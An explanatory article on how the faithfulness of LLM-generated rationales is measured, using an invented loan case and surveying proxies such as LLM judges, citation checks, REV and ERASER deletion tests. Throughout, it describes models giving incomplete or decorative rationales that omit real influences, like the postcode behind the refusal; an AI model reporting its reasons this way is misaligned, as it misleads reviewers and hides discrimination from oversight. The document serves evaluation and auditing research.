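# Explanation validity proxies for LLM-generated rationales: how they are defined, computed and validated

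## What an explanation validity proxy is and what it can stand for

An explanation validity proxy is a measurable score that stands in for whether the reasons a large language model gives for an answer are the reasons that produced it, which nobody can observe directly. For example, a model that answers "refuse this loan" can also write a fluent paragraph explaining why, but that paragraph may not describe what led to the refusal.

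The term "explanation validity proxy" has no settled definition. Researchers more often speak of faithfulness metrics, and some explicitly treat these metrics as proxies. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares several and treats them as proxies because no gold metric exists when the model's underlying reasoning is unknown. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, by Mahon, Ford and Hackett, describes a long-standing philosophical debate about what makes an explanation good, which AI has revived. Here, an explanation validity proxy is any measurable score used as a stand-in for whether a rationale gives the real reasons for an answer, which cannot be observed. This includes both a grader's mark out of five and the result of a controlled experiment on the model.

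### A refused loan

An invented case illustrates the differences. A lender gives a language model the text of each loan application, with instructions to answer "approve" or "refuse" and give a reason. This setup is realistic, since *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) examines models in this role that work from natural-language instructions alone, without extra training. One applicant has spent 14 months in her present job and lives in postcode A. The model refuses her and gives a single reason, that her employment history is too short to show a stable income.

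Her postcode also moved the answer. The lender can discover this only by running altered copies of her file. Each copy is a counterfactual, a version of the input changed in one or a few respects to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the copies, identical in everything else, come out like this:

| Time in present job | Postcode A (the applicant's) | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Refuse | Approve |
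| 6 years | Approve | Approve |

The model rejects only applicants who have both a short employment history and postcode A. Someone in the next postcode with the same 14 months of employment gets the loan. Omitting the postcode from the explanation is serious because many lenders are legally required to give reasons, and a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or wealth. SAFE's *Policy Letter 114*, from a financial research institute in Frankfurt, warns that where several plausible explanations exist, an institution can choose one that hides such indirect discrimination.

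### Kinds of rationale

A rationale is text in which a model gives reasons for its answer. If the model writes it after the answer, it is a post-hoc rationale. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two orders formally. Write $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the answer, $z$ for a post-hoc rationale and $r$ for a chain of thought. Then a post-hoc rationale arises by

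$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y}),$$

and a chain of thought by

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r).$$

The notation $a \sim p(a \mid b)$ means that the model draws $a$ from its probabilities for $a$ given $b$. In the post-hoc order, the answer comes before the rationale, so the rationale cannot have caused the answer and can at best describe it. A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model conditions on it when answering. But the file alone might have been enough to produce the refusal, whatever the reasoning text said, so Sun treats the faithfulness of a chain of thought as something to test.

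An extractive rationale consists of words quoted from the input. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), following an earlier survey, lists these "highlights" alongside free-text and structured explanations. In the loan case, an extractive rationale might be the line of the application that gives the start date of the job. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates the appeal of quotes with a made-up example in which a model marks a comment for removal because it contains a swear word, though the word is used to praise a restaurant's barbecue. If a free-text explanation calls the word a personal attack, a reader who sees only that explanation cannot refute it. With the sentence quoted, the reader could see that the word was meant as praise.

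An auditor can check whether quoted words occur in the input and whether they support the answer, but neither check establishes that the model relied on those words. Elbakian and Carton accept this and hold that any explanation obtained by prompting, whether or not it quotes the input, is intrinsically unfaithful because it is only more text generated alongside the answer. They instead study what the correctness of the explanation indicates about the correctness of the answer, which they call "external faithfulness".

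### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two properties that earlier writers had defined but many papers still conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's answer. An explanation can have either without the other. One of their examples is a system with a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. The generator learns to sound like those people, but nothing guarantees that its text matches what the predictor did.

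They worry most about people mistaking plausible text for the real reasoning. A judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of why. If that account is unfaithful, the fact that it convinces may be the worst outcome, because it has legal consequences. The loan rationale poses the same risk on a smaller scale. Most credit officers would accept a short employment history as a reason, so they would have no cause to look at the postcode.

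Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model reached any answer.

Terminology varies between papers. Jacovi and Goldberg found that plausibility is also called "persuasiveness", and that faithfulness, or something close to it, is also called "fidelity", "trustworthiness" and "descriptive accuracy". Some definitions also combine properties that can diverge. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) defines faithfulness by whether "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence" supports the rationale. The applicant's file supports the statement about her employment,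 so that statement could count as faithful under this definition even if the model refused her solely because of her address.

### Why people have to infer faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can supply correct labels to train a grader, and the field has no agreed ground truth. Asking the model again does not help either. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates its explanation through the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. A developer with access to the model's internal parameters can examine the computation itself, but Sun cautions that a match between a rationale and selected internal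 signals may cover only part of the computation.

That leaves inference from behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a compact account of how the inference goes. A model with parameters $\theta$ takes a prompt $X$ and produces a decision $Y$ and an explanation $Z$:

$$Y = f_\theta(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g_\theta(X, Y, U_Z).$$

The terms $U_Y$ and $U_Z$ collect hidden factors such as the training data, the model's general tendencies and the randomness in generating text. Outsiders cannot observe these factors directly, but an experimenter can make one change $\Delta$ to the prompt and check whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions $\Delta$. The paper defines faithfulness operationally as alignment between these two observations. In the loan example, the model approves the file with 14 months' employment and postcode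 B. Changing the postcode to A flips the decision, but the new rationale mentions only employment, so it fails on postcode. The procedure can detect only the influences that the experimenter thinks to vary.

Inferences like this one rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three behind the tests in use when they wrote, without necessarily endorsing them. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The invented lender's model violates the independence condition, since postcode A counts against an applicant only when her employment history is short.

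Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions fail for large language models. The same model can give different outputs on the same input. Removing a comma can change an answer, which makes it unclear what counts as a "similar input". A model may also disregard the input and answer from what it learned in training. These are good reasons to distrust any single test, but they don't make all such tests worthless. Jacovi and Goldberg had already given up on strict faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. It will therefore deviate from that reasoning on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They called instead for a graded notion of faithfulness that specifies how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which range of inputs.

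### Three meanings of "validity"

The word "validity" brings a further confusion, because writers on explanations use it for different properties.

One use concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have produced a different answer. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls such an explanation valid if the change alters the model's prediction. "With six years in the job, the applicant would have been approved" is valid, and so is the same sentence about moving to postcode B. To find out whether "With 18 months in the job" is valid, the lender would have to run the model on that version of the file. Each valid explanation identifies one change that alters the prediction, but not how many others would.

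Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, apply this idea to explanations that people wrote for reasoning datasets. They gather the explanation and the relevant parts of the problem into a set of premises $P$, treat the correct answer as a conclusion $c$, and ask whether $P \models c$, that is, whether $P$ entails $c$. Annotators then place each case in one of five classes:

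- valid, with every premise needed;
- valid, with redundant premises;
- invalid, but repairable by adding a plausible missing premise;
- invalid because of a logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all";
- no discernible argument.

The loan rationale belongs in the third class. It needs a rule to get from "14 months in the job" to "refuse", perhaps that the lender refuses everyone with less than two years in a job. Adding that rule makes the argument valid but misdescribes the model, which approves applicants with 14 months' employment in postcode B. Repairing the logic of a rationale can therefore make it less faithful.

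In measurement theory, a score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) uses the word this way when it calls its metric "a valid and reliable instrument" for measuring the faithfulness of explanations. In "explanation validity proxy", "validity" describes the explanation, which is valid if it gives the real reasons for the model's output, so validity here is close to faithfulness. The proxy itself is good if it is valid in the measurement sense, that is, if it measures whether explanations give those reasons.

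### Five claims that a score might support

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) separates three claims about language models as accounts of human decisions: that they predict a decision, that they produce a plausible rationale for it, and that they explain it. Wang argues that each claim needs its own evidence, because a system can succeed at the weaker ones and fail at the strongest. Requiring separate evidence is also useful when a model accounts for its own decisions. A score for the loan rationale might support any of five claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

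| Claim | The loan rationale | A way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The stated facts are true | Holds: the applicant has 14 months in her job | Compare the rationale with verified records |
| Each stated reason influenced the answer | Holds: with six years in the job, the model approves | Change the stated reason and rerun the model |
| No influential reason is missing | Fails: the postcode also mattered | Change things that the rationale leaves out |
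| The rationale predicts other answers | Holds in part | Ask an observer to predict the model's answers on related files |
| A reviewer can act on it | Barely holds: it names a field but no sufficient length | Ask what a reviewer could do next |

A rationale can be wrong about the applicant but right about what influenced the model's answer, or the reverse. Suppose the model had misread 14 months as four and refused the applicant for that reason. A rationale citing "four months in the job" would be false about her but would correctly identify what influenced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that an incorrect prediction can come with a faithful explanation. In the reverse case, the rationale might cite a credit card that the applicant did open last year, even though removing the card from the file would not change the answer.

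A rationale can name only real influences and still leave others out, as in the loan case. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a similar distinction for chains of thought by measuring sufficiency, completeness and necessity separately. Roughly, these are whether the text is enough to fix the answer, whether it leaves out anything that mattered, and whether the answer depends on it. Many tests for omissions add a hint to the question, meaning a cue that points to a particular answer, and check whether the rationale mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a missing mention can be a misleading proxy for unfaithfulness. The dispute is partly about whether "unfaithful" means that a stated reason is false or that a real one is missing, and a lender who receives that verdict needs to know which. Completeness is harder to establish than the truth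 of the stated reasons, because the lender could test the postcode and still overlook an effect of the applicant's first name.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. An observer sees the model's answer, with and without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a nearby counterfactual. How well someone who has the rationale can do this is usually called simulatability. A credit officer who has read the loan rationale will expect refusals for applicants with 14 months' employment and approvals for those with six years. She will be right about everyone in postcode A but wrong about applicants with short employment in postcode B. Her success rate therefore depends on which files she sees, and the rationale would score perfectly on a test that varied only employment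 within postcode A. Even a complete list of influences would not guarantee success. If she were told that both employment and postcode mattered, she still could not say what the model does at 20 months.

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) describes what a human reviewer needs in order to act when a model passes on a high-risk financial case: which data are missing, why they matter and what would resolve the case. Its example of an empty rationale is "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation". The loan rationale is better because it directs the reviewer to the employment record, though she cannot tell from it what length of employment would be enough. Even a rationale that does support action can be dangerous, since Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The loan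 rationale omits the postcode, so the reviewer may confirm the 14 months of employment and close the file while the postcode goes on affecting refusals.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements or different graders agree. Suppose the lender uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, to mark the loan rationale from one to five. If the judge gives the same text a four today and a two tomorrow, the mark is of little use for comparing rationales. Variation can also come from the lender's model, which may write a different rationale or reach a different decision when it runs on the same file again. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore advise against treating a single run as definitive. To separate the two sources of variation, the lender can have the judge grade one fixed text repeatedly, then grade rationales from repeated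 runs. Graders can also agree and share a mistake. Five judges that see only the application and the rationale may all wrongly give it a high mark because none of them has seen the results for the altered copies.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* supports its metric partly by showing that the scores correlate with LLM judges' ratings. That correlation is evidence about what the judges perceive as faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that human graders can only assess plausibility, and the objection seems to apply equally to a model that reads the same text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that researchers now use "faithfulness" for a family of related constructs. A classifier that searches a chain of thought for words referring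 to a hint measures whether the hint is mentioned, while a classifier with a different criterion measures something else. The paper attributes the gap between their results to this difference in constructs, not to measurement error. If that is right, averaging the results would not make them more accurate. Wang suggests a check that also works for the loan example, in which a second model is given the applicant's file and the word "refuse" and asked for reasons. It will very likely write about her employment history too. The second model had no part in the decision, so if its text scores as high as the original rationale, that score is no evidence that the original describes what caused the first model's decision.

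## Scoring the text of a rationale

The easiest proxies to compute require no experiments on the model that wrote the rationale. A grader needs only the rationale and the answer, often with the input and any documents the rationale cites. The lender could score every refusal this way, even if it rents its model from another company and knows nothing about the model's internals. But a grader cannot tell from the text alone that the postcode affected the loan decision.

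### Grades from people and LLM judges

A rubric sets the questions a grader answers and the marks for each answer. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers a question, an answer and an explanation, and asked whether the explanation justified the answer. Workers who said yes then rated how much information it added, from 0 for none to 3 for enough. Three workers graded each explanation, and any that the majority rejected got −1. The loan rationale would probably pass the yes-or-no question and score 1 or 2 for information. The rubric would not prompt workers to ask about postcodes.

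An LLM judge can apply a rubric to far more text than people can, though different judges may disagree about the same rationale. Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, combine a judge with two automatic measures. Their large model assigns patents to technical classes and gives reasons, and they want a smaller model to learn mostly from the cases whose reasons look sound. Each case $x$ gets three scores:

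$$\text{SC}(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(\phi(r_i), \phi(r_j)\big)$$

$$\text{CEA}(x) = \frac{1}{|\hat{Y}|} \sum_{\hat{y} \in \hat{Y}} \cos\big(\phi(r), \phi(d_{\hat{y}})\big)$$

$$\text{LAS}(x) = \sigma\big(\text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}(r, \hat{y})\big)$$

Here $\phi$ turns a text into a vector, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. Self-consistency (SC) is the average similarity between $k$ rationales that the model writes for the same patent. Class entailment alignment (CEA) compares the rationale $r$ with a definition $d_{\hat{y}}$ of each class in the predicted set $\hat{Y}$. LLM agreement (LAS) is another model's rating of how plausible the rationale is for the label, which $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The unweighted average of the three scores correlated with expert judgments at $r = 0.685$, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation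 in those judgments.

The loan rationale would score well on all three. If the lender's model cites short employment every time it is run on this file, self-consistency will be close to 1. A model that never mentions that it used the postcode would score higher on self-consistency than one that mentions this in half its runs.

### Overlap with reasons that people marked

Some datasets come with passages that people have marked as the evidence for the correct answer. A program can compare these passages with the ones that a model quotes. If $M$ is the text that the model quotes and $H$ the text that people marked, then

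$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the model's quotes that people also marked. Recall $R$ is the share of the marked text that the model quoted, and $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the two.

Elbakian and Carton computed these scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five datasets, asking the models to quote evidence before answering. On SciFact, where the task is to check scientific claims against abstracts, GPT-4's mean $F_1$ was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On a dataset of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, the figures were 0.85 and 0.15. But on HealthFC, a set of medical questions, they were 0.37 and 0.29, and the gap was not statistically significant. So on some tasks low overlap is a good warning that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't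 show how the model reached that answer.

A model may have good evidence for its answer even when its rationale overlaps little with the marked evidence. Elbakian and Carton reran the cases in which a model had missed much of the marked evidence, once with the marked passages deleted and once with them pointed out. GPT-4 got the answer right both times in 60% of these cases on a reading-comprehension dataset, 65% on HealthFC and 76% on a dataset of clinical trials. In those cases, the documents evidently contained enough other evidence to support the right answer.

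In the loan example, overlap can score a less candid rationale above a more candid one. Suppose a credit officer marks the line with the applicant's job start date as the reason to refuse her. A rationale that quotes only this line gets an $F_1$ of 1. A more candid rationale that also quotes an equally long line with her postcode has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its $F_1$ drops to 0.67. The model scores lower for disclosing a reason that no credit officer would have marked, which is the disclosure an auditor most wants.

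### Checking that citations exist and support the claim

A program can also check whether a quoted passage occurs in the source. In Elbakian and Carton's experiment, the standard GPT-4 returned no genuine quotes on at most 2% of items. GPT-4 Turbo, which they used for the longer documents, returned none on 40% of the clinical-trial items.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a fuller version of this check for anti-money-laundering work. Banks' monitoring software raises many alerts, and someone has to decide whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each one. For each alert, their system retrieves a bundle of evidence (policy text, customer records, transactions, similar past cases), labels every item, and requires the language model to cite items by label in every paragraph of its rationale. They report two scores. Citation validity is the share of cited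 labels that exist in the bundle. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose cited items contain the names and numbers in the sentence.

| System | Citation validity | Evidence support | Appropriate response when key evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

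Retrieval almost eliminated made-up citations, but it did much less to improve the rate in the last column, which is how often the model stopped citing a deleted item and adjusted its reasoning or decision as expected. Torres and colleagues had anticipated that a model could cite relevant-looking passages while deciding on some other basis, and they call such references "decorative citations". They therefore added counterfactual checks, which alter the alert or withdraw a piece of evidence and test whether the decision and rationale change to match.

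The rise from 0.57 to 0.76 should be discounted somewhat, because the system accepts a counterfactual only if the rewritten rationale fits the altered facts, which is close to what the test measures. Its software also rejects citations to items that are not in the bundle, which makes half of the removal test easy to pass. The alerts were synthetic, and the paper does not name the language models or give error bars. Still, the middle row is enough to support the point about citations, since nearly all of that system's references were real, yet it responded properly little more than half the time when a key one was removed.

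Evidence support is also a narrow test. The rationale "The applicant has been in her job for 14 months, which is too short" passes if the cited record contains the figure 14 months. The test doesn't check whether 14 months is too short, although the refusal supposedly rests on that judgment.

### Measuring what a rationale adds

A rationale can have perfect citations and still say nothing. "We are refusing an applicant who has 14 months in her job" is true and easy to source, but it only joins the file to the answer. Chen and colleagues designed REV in 2022 to detect vacuous rationales of this kind. For each input $x$ and answer $y$ they construct a baseline sentence $b$ that combines the two. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two evaluator models. One,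 $g'$, predicts the answer from the baseline alone, and the other, $g$, also gets the rationale $r$:

$$\text{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y).$$

Each term is the log of the probability the evaluator gives to $y$. If $g'$ gives "refuse" a probability of 0.5 and $g$ gives it 0.8, REV is $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. A score of zero means the rationale added nothing to the baseline, and a negative score means it made the answer less probable.

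For 80% of 250 explanations written by GPT-3, the sign of REV matched human judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer. But REV is a poor measure of whether the answer or the explanation is correct. GPT-3 answered 77% of a set of commonsense questions correctly and Google's LaMDA 59%, yet their rationales had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99 respectively. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV ignores factual accuracy and can give a high score to a rationale for a wrong answer. In the loan case, an invented missed payment would help $g$ to predict "refuse" and raise the score. The evaluators are also separate models trained on explanations that people wrote, so how much a text helps them doesn't show whether it describes the lender's model.

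### The Santander study

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, of the Santander AI Lab, applied text scoring to the problem of empty deferrals in banking. They generated 300 synthetic cases for each test condition, including credit approvals, fraud alerts and sanctions screening. Llama 3.1 70B could approve a case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it. In the text-only regime, the model read the bank's policy in its prompt and interpreted it alone. In the mechanical regime, fixed rules outside the model decided the clear-cut cases, for example by deferring any file less than 15% complete, and further checks constrained what the model did with the rest.

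The researchers gave each deferral $d$ three sub-scores between 0 and 1. Specificity, $s(d)$, is for naming details of the case. Explanatory linkage, $e(d)$, is for saying why they prevent a decision, and boundary shift, $b(d)$, for saying what would resolve it. With $D$ as the set of all deferrals and a quality floor $\tau = 0.3$, the Cosmetic Deadlock Rate is the share of deferrals that count as vacuous:

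$$\text{CDL} = \frac{|\{d \in D : s(d) < \tau \ \text{or} \ e(d) < \tau\}|}{|D|}.$$

Deferral Information Utilisation averages the geometric means of the sub-scores:

$$\text{DIU} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \big(s(d) \cdot e(d) \cdot b(d)\big)^{1/3}.$$

Low CDL and high DIU are good. The two can disagree about the same text, however. Take a deferral with sub-scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. Its explanatory linkage is below 0.3, so it counts as vacuous. Its contribution to DIU is

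$$(0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.5)^{1/3} = 0.06^{1/3} \approx 0.39,$$

which is above the text-only average of 0.298. A deferral that "carries no information" according to CDL would therefore improve that regime's information score. The opposite happens when a deferral is specific and well argued but its boundary shift is zero. CDL doesn't count it as vacuous, and it adds nothing to DIU.

The sub-scores come from a word-matching checklist. A text gets 0.15 for explanatory linkage if it contains a phrase like "due to", and 0.15 for boundary shift if it asks for "additional information". One of the paper's worked examples is a deferral full of boilerplate about complexity and careful consideration. It scores 0.25 for specificity, 0.45 for explanatory linkage and 0.20 for boundary shift, which makes it vacuous by a small margin. Adding the word "specifically" would raise specificity by 0.10 to 0.35,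 and the deferral would pass without containing any more information. The same example passes with a floor of 0.2 and fails with a floor of 0.3, which casts doubt on the paper's statement that CDL does not change for floors between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Testing the headline result

CDL fell from 0.273 in the text-only regime to 0.074 in the mechanical regime, a reduction of 73%. The drop comes from deferrals that the model did not write. When a fixed rule defers a case, the software fills in a template that cites the exact figure and threshold, and the researchers give every template a perfect 1 on all three sub-scores without running the checklist. Templates therefore never count as vacuous, and including them lowers CDL whatever the model writes. For the deferrals that the model itself wrote under the mechanical regime, CDL was about 0.41. The researchers report this figure, call it comparable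 to the text-only one, and attribute the overall improvement to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Only the model's own deferrals can be vacuous, so an overall CDL of 0.074 and a rate of 0.41 for the model's own deferrals imply that the model wrote about 18% of the deferrals. The other 82% were templates with perfect scores, which would put DIU at 0.82 or higher, but the paper reports 0.766. If that DIU and the overall CDL are both right, the rate for the model's own deferrals was at most about 0.32. Neither 0.32 nor 0.41 is evidence that the model's writing improved.

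The 0.273 is also based on very little data. The paper says the number of text-only deferrals is low but does not report it. Three vacuous deferrals out of eleven would give this rate, and a sample of about that size would give the reported standard deviation of 0.14. If there were eleven, reclassifying a single deferral would move the rate to 0.18 or 0.36. The headline reduction in CDL under normal conditions is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the change −0.51 to 0.06, adjusted p = 0.162). The rise in DIU from 0.298 to 0.766 is significant, but it also depends on the templates' automatic scores.

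The same scoring rule affects the paper's stated central finding. In one stress test that removed information from the files, the mechanical regime's DIU rose to 0.852 while its decision accuracy, measured as a correlation on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.884 to 0.285. The paper concludes that the quality of governance can survive a collapse in accuracy. But the rise in DIU could also come from more files receiving template rationales, which get perfect scores. The files were 52% complete on average, and the test roughly halved that, which puts a typical file below the 30% mark at which a rule overrides the model and either defers or escalates the case. Whichever explanation is right, a bank that monitored only the text score would have seen an improvement just as its decisions got much worse.

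Two further tests in the study measure decisions rather than wording. In the framing test, the researchers reordered the fields of each case and softened the language about risk, but left the numbers unchanged. The decision changed in 33.3% of cases in the text-only regime and 26.0% in the mechanical one. A reviewer could not have learned this from the rationales, however specific they were. In the failure-visibility test, the researchers cut completeness to 10% in a fifth of the cases. The system newly deferred or escalated 35% of these cases in the text-only regime and 55% in the mechanical one. Not all of the remaining 45% are misses, because the test also counts a case as a failure if the system had already deferred it before the cut.

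### What persuasive text does to readers

Rubric grades depend on how a text strikes its reader, so it matters how explanations affect readers' judgment. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers split them into five groups of 25, which differed in what accompanied the answer.

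| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong ("false trust") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

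Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their results support a weaker claim. False trust, as they define it, was highest when people saw no explanation. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by less than four percentage points with a one-sided argument and did not rise with a chain of thought. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a four-point difference could easily be chance, and the main text gives no significance tests. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers less often, which is promising but could also be chance.

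The researchers also asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the chains of thought. DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers and the chains of thought, while DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments afterwards, with instructions to explain why the given answer was correct. Participants were therefore more likely to say that a text helped them understand the process when it came from a model that had taken no part in it. Rubric scores are likely to show the same preference when people grade how well a rationale explains a decision.

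*Explaining Too Much?* reports a similar result from a larger experiment, in which 559 people worked on ten problems in the style of the American law-school admission test. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning trusted the model more than those who saw only its answers, but they did no better on the problems.

### Which of the five claims a text score supports

Text scoring can support the claim that the stated facts are true. If the rationale gives 14 months and this matches the employer's record, the figure is true as long as the record is right. Text scoring can also partially support the claim that a reviewer can act on the rationale. A checklist like Santander's can flag texts that name neither a missing document nor a condition for approval, but someone has to read a sample of the texts that pass, because some may pass only because they contain the word "specifically".

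None of these scores can establish that a stated reason influenced the answer, or that no other reason did. They also do not show that the rationale predicts the model's other answers. REV comes closest to this, but its evaluators predict only the answer the model has already given on the same file.

A faithful rationale can also fail a text check, since a model that misread the file may accurately report the mistaken figure it used. To find out whether employment mattered, the lender has to change the number of months and run the model again.

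## Changing the input to test the stated reasons

An experiment of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose a factor that may have influenced the answer.
2. Make a copy of the input in which only that factor differs.
3. Run the model on the original and on the copy.
4. Record whether the answer moved.
5. Record whether the rationale named the factor.

If the factor was already in the file, the experimenter looks for it in the original rationale. If the edit added the factor, the experimenter looks in the rationale for the edited copy, because the factor could appear only there.

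Suppose the loan rationale also gives a second reason, a credit card that the applicant opened last year. Four edits to her file could then come out like this:

| Edit | Model's answer | Did the rationale name the factor? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months in the job becomes 6 years | Changes to "approve" | Yes | A stated reason that had influence |
| Postcode A becomes postcode B | Changes to "approve" | No | An influence that the rationale omits |
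| Credit card removed | Stays at "refuse" | Yes | A stated reason with no visible influence |
| Phone number changed | Stays at "refuse" | No | An irrelevant detail, rightly left out |

The credit-card result is weaker evidence against the rationale than the postcode result, because the card may have counted against her even though the other facts were enough for a refusal.

### Deleting the quoted words

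DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave this experiment a standard form for extractive rationales. Their benchmark combines seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its answer $j$ on input $x$, and $r$ for the words it quotes. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

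Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's original answer when the experimenter deletes the quoted words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only those words, so lower is better.

Suppose the lender's model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 on the full file and quotes only the line with the job's start date. Without that line the probability falls to 0.3, so comprehensiveness is 0.6. With only that line it is 0.4, so sufficiency is 0.5, which is poor. If the model also quoted the postcode line, the two lines together might give a probability of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0.05. A poor sufficiency score can therefore reveal that a reason is missing even if nobody has thought of the postcode. Comprehensiveness is high here despite the omission, because the refusal depends on both facts and deleting either one undoes it.

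DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare methods of ranking words by importance. One method uses the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the original model's answers on many altered copies of the input. On a set of commonsense questions, the attention ranking matched the words people had marked better than LIME's did (0.606 against 0.544, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.223 on average, against 0.080 for attention and 0.072 for a random ranking. The deletion test somewhat favours LIME, because LIME also works by altering the input.

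Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything the model normally handles. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) imagine two sentences that are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". A model labels the first positive and the second negative, and each explanation identifies the last word. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases. Whichever label the model gives that text, one of the two explanations fails the test, although both identified the word that decided the answer.

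In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had models sort food-recall notices by hazard. When the researchers masked every word, Google's Gemma 7B put 92% of the notices under "foreign bodies", while Meta's Llama 3 8B replied in 83% of cases that the text was missing. A model may therefore change its answer because text is missing, whatever the masked words said. An unchanged answer can also mislead. If a lender's model refuses an application because of the applicant's employment, it might refuse again with the employment line removed because the file is now incomplete.

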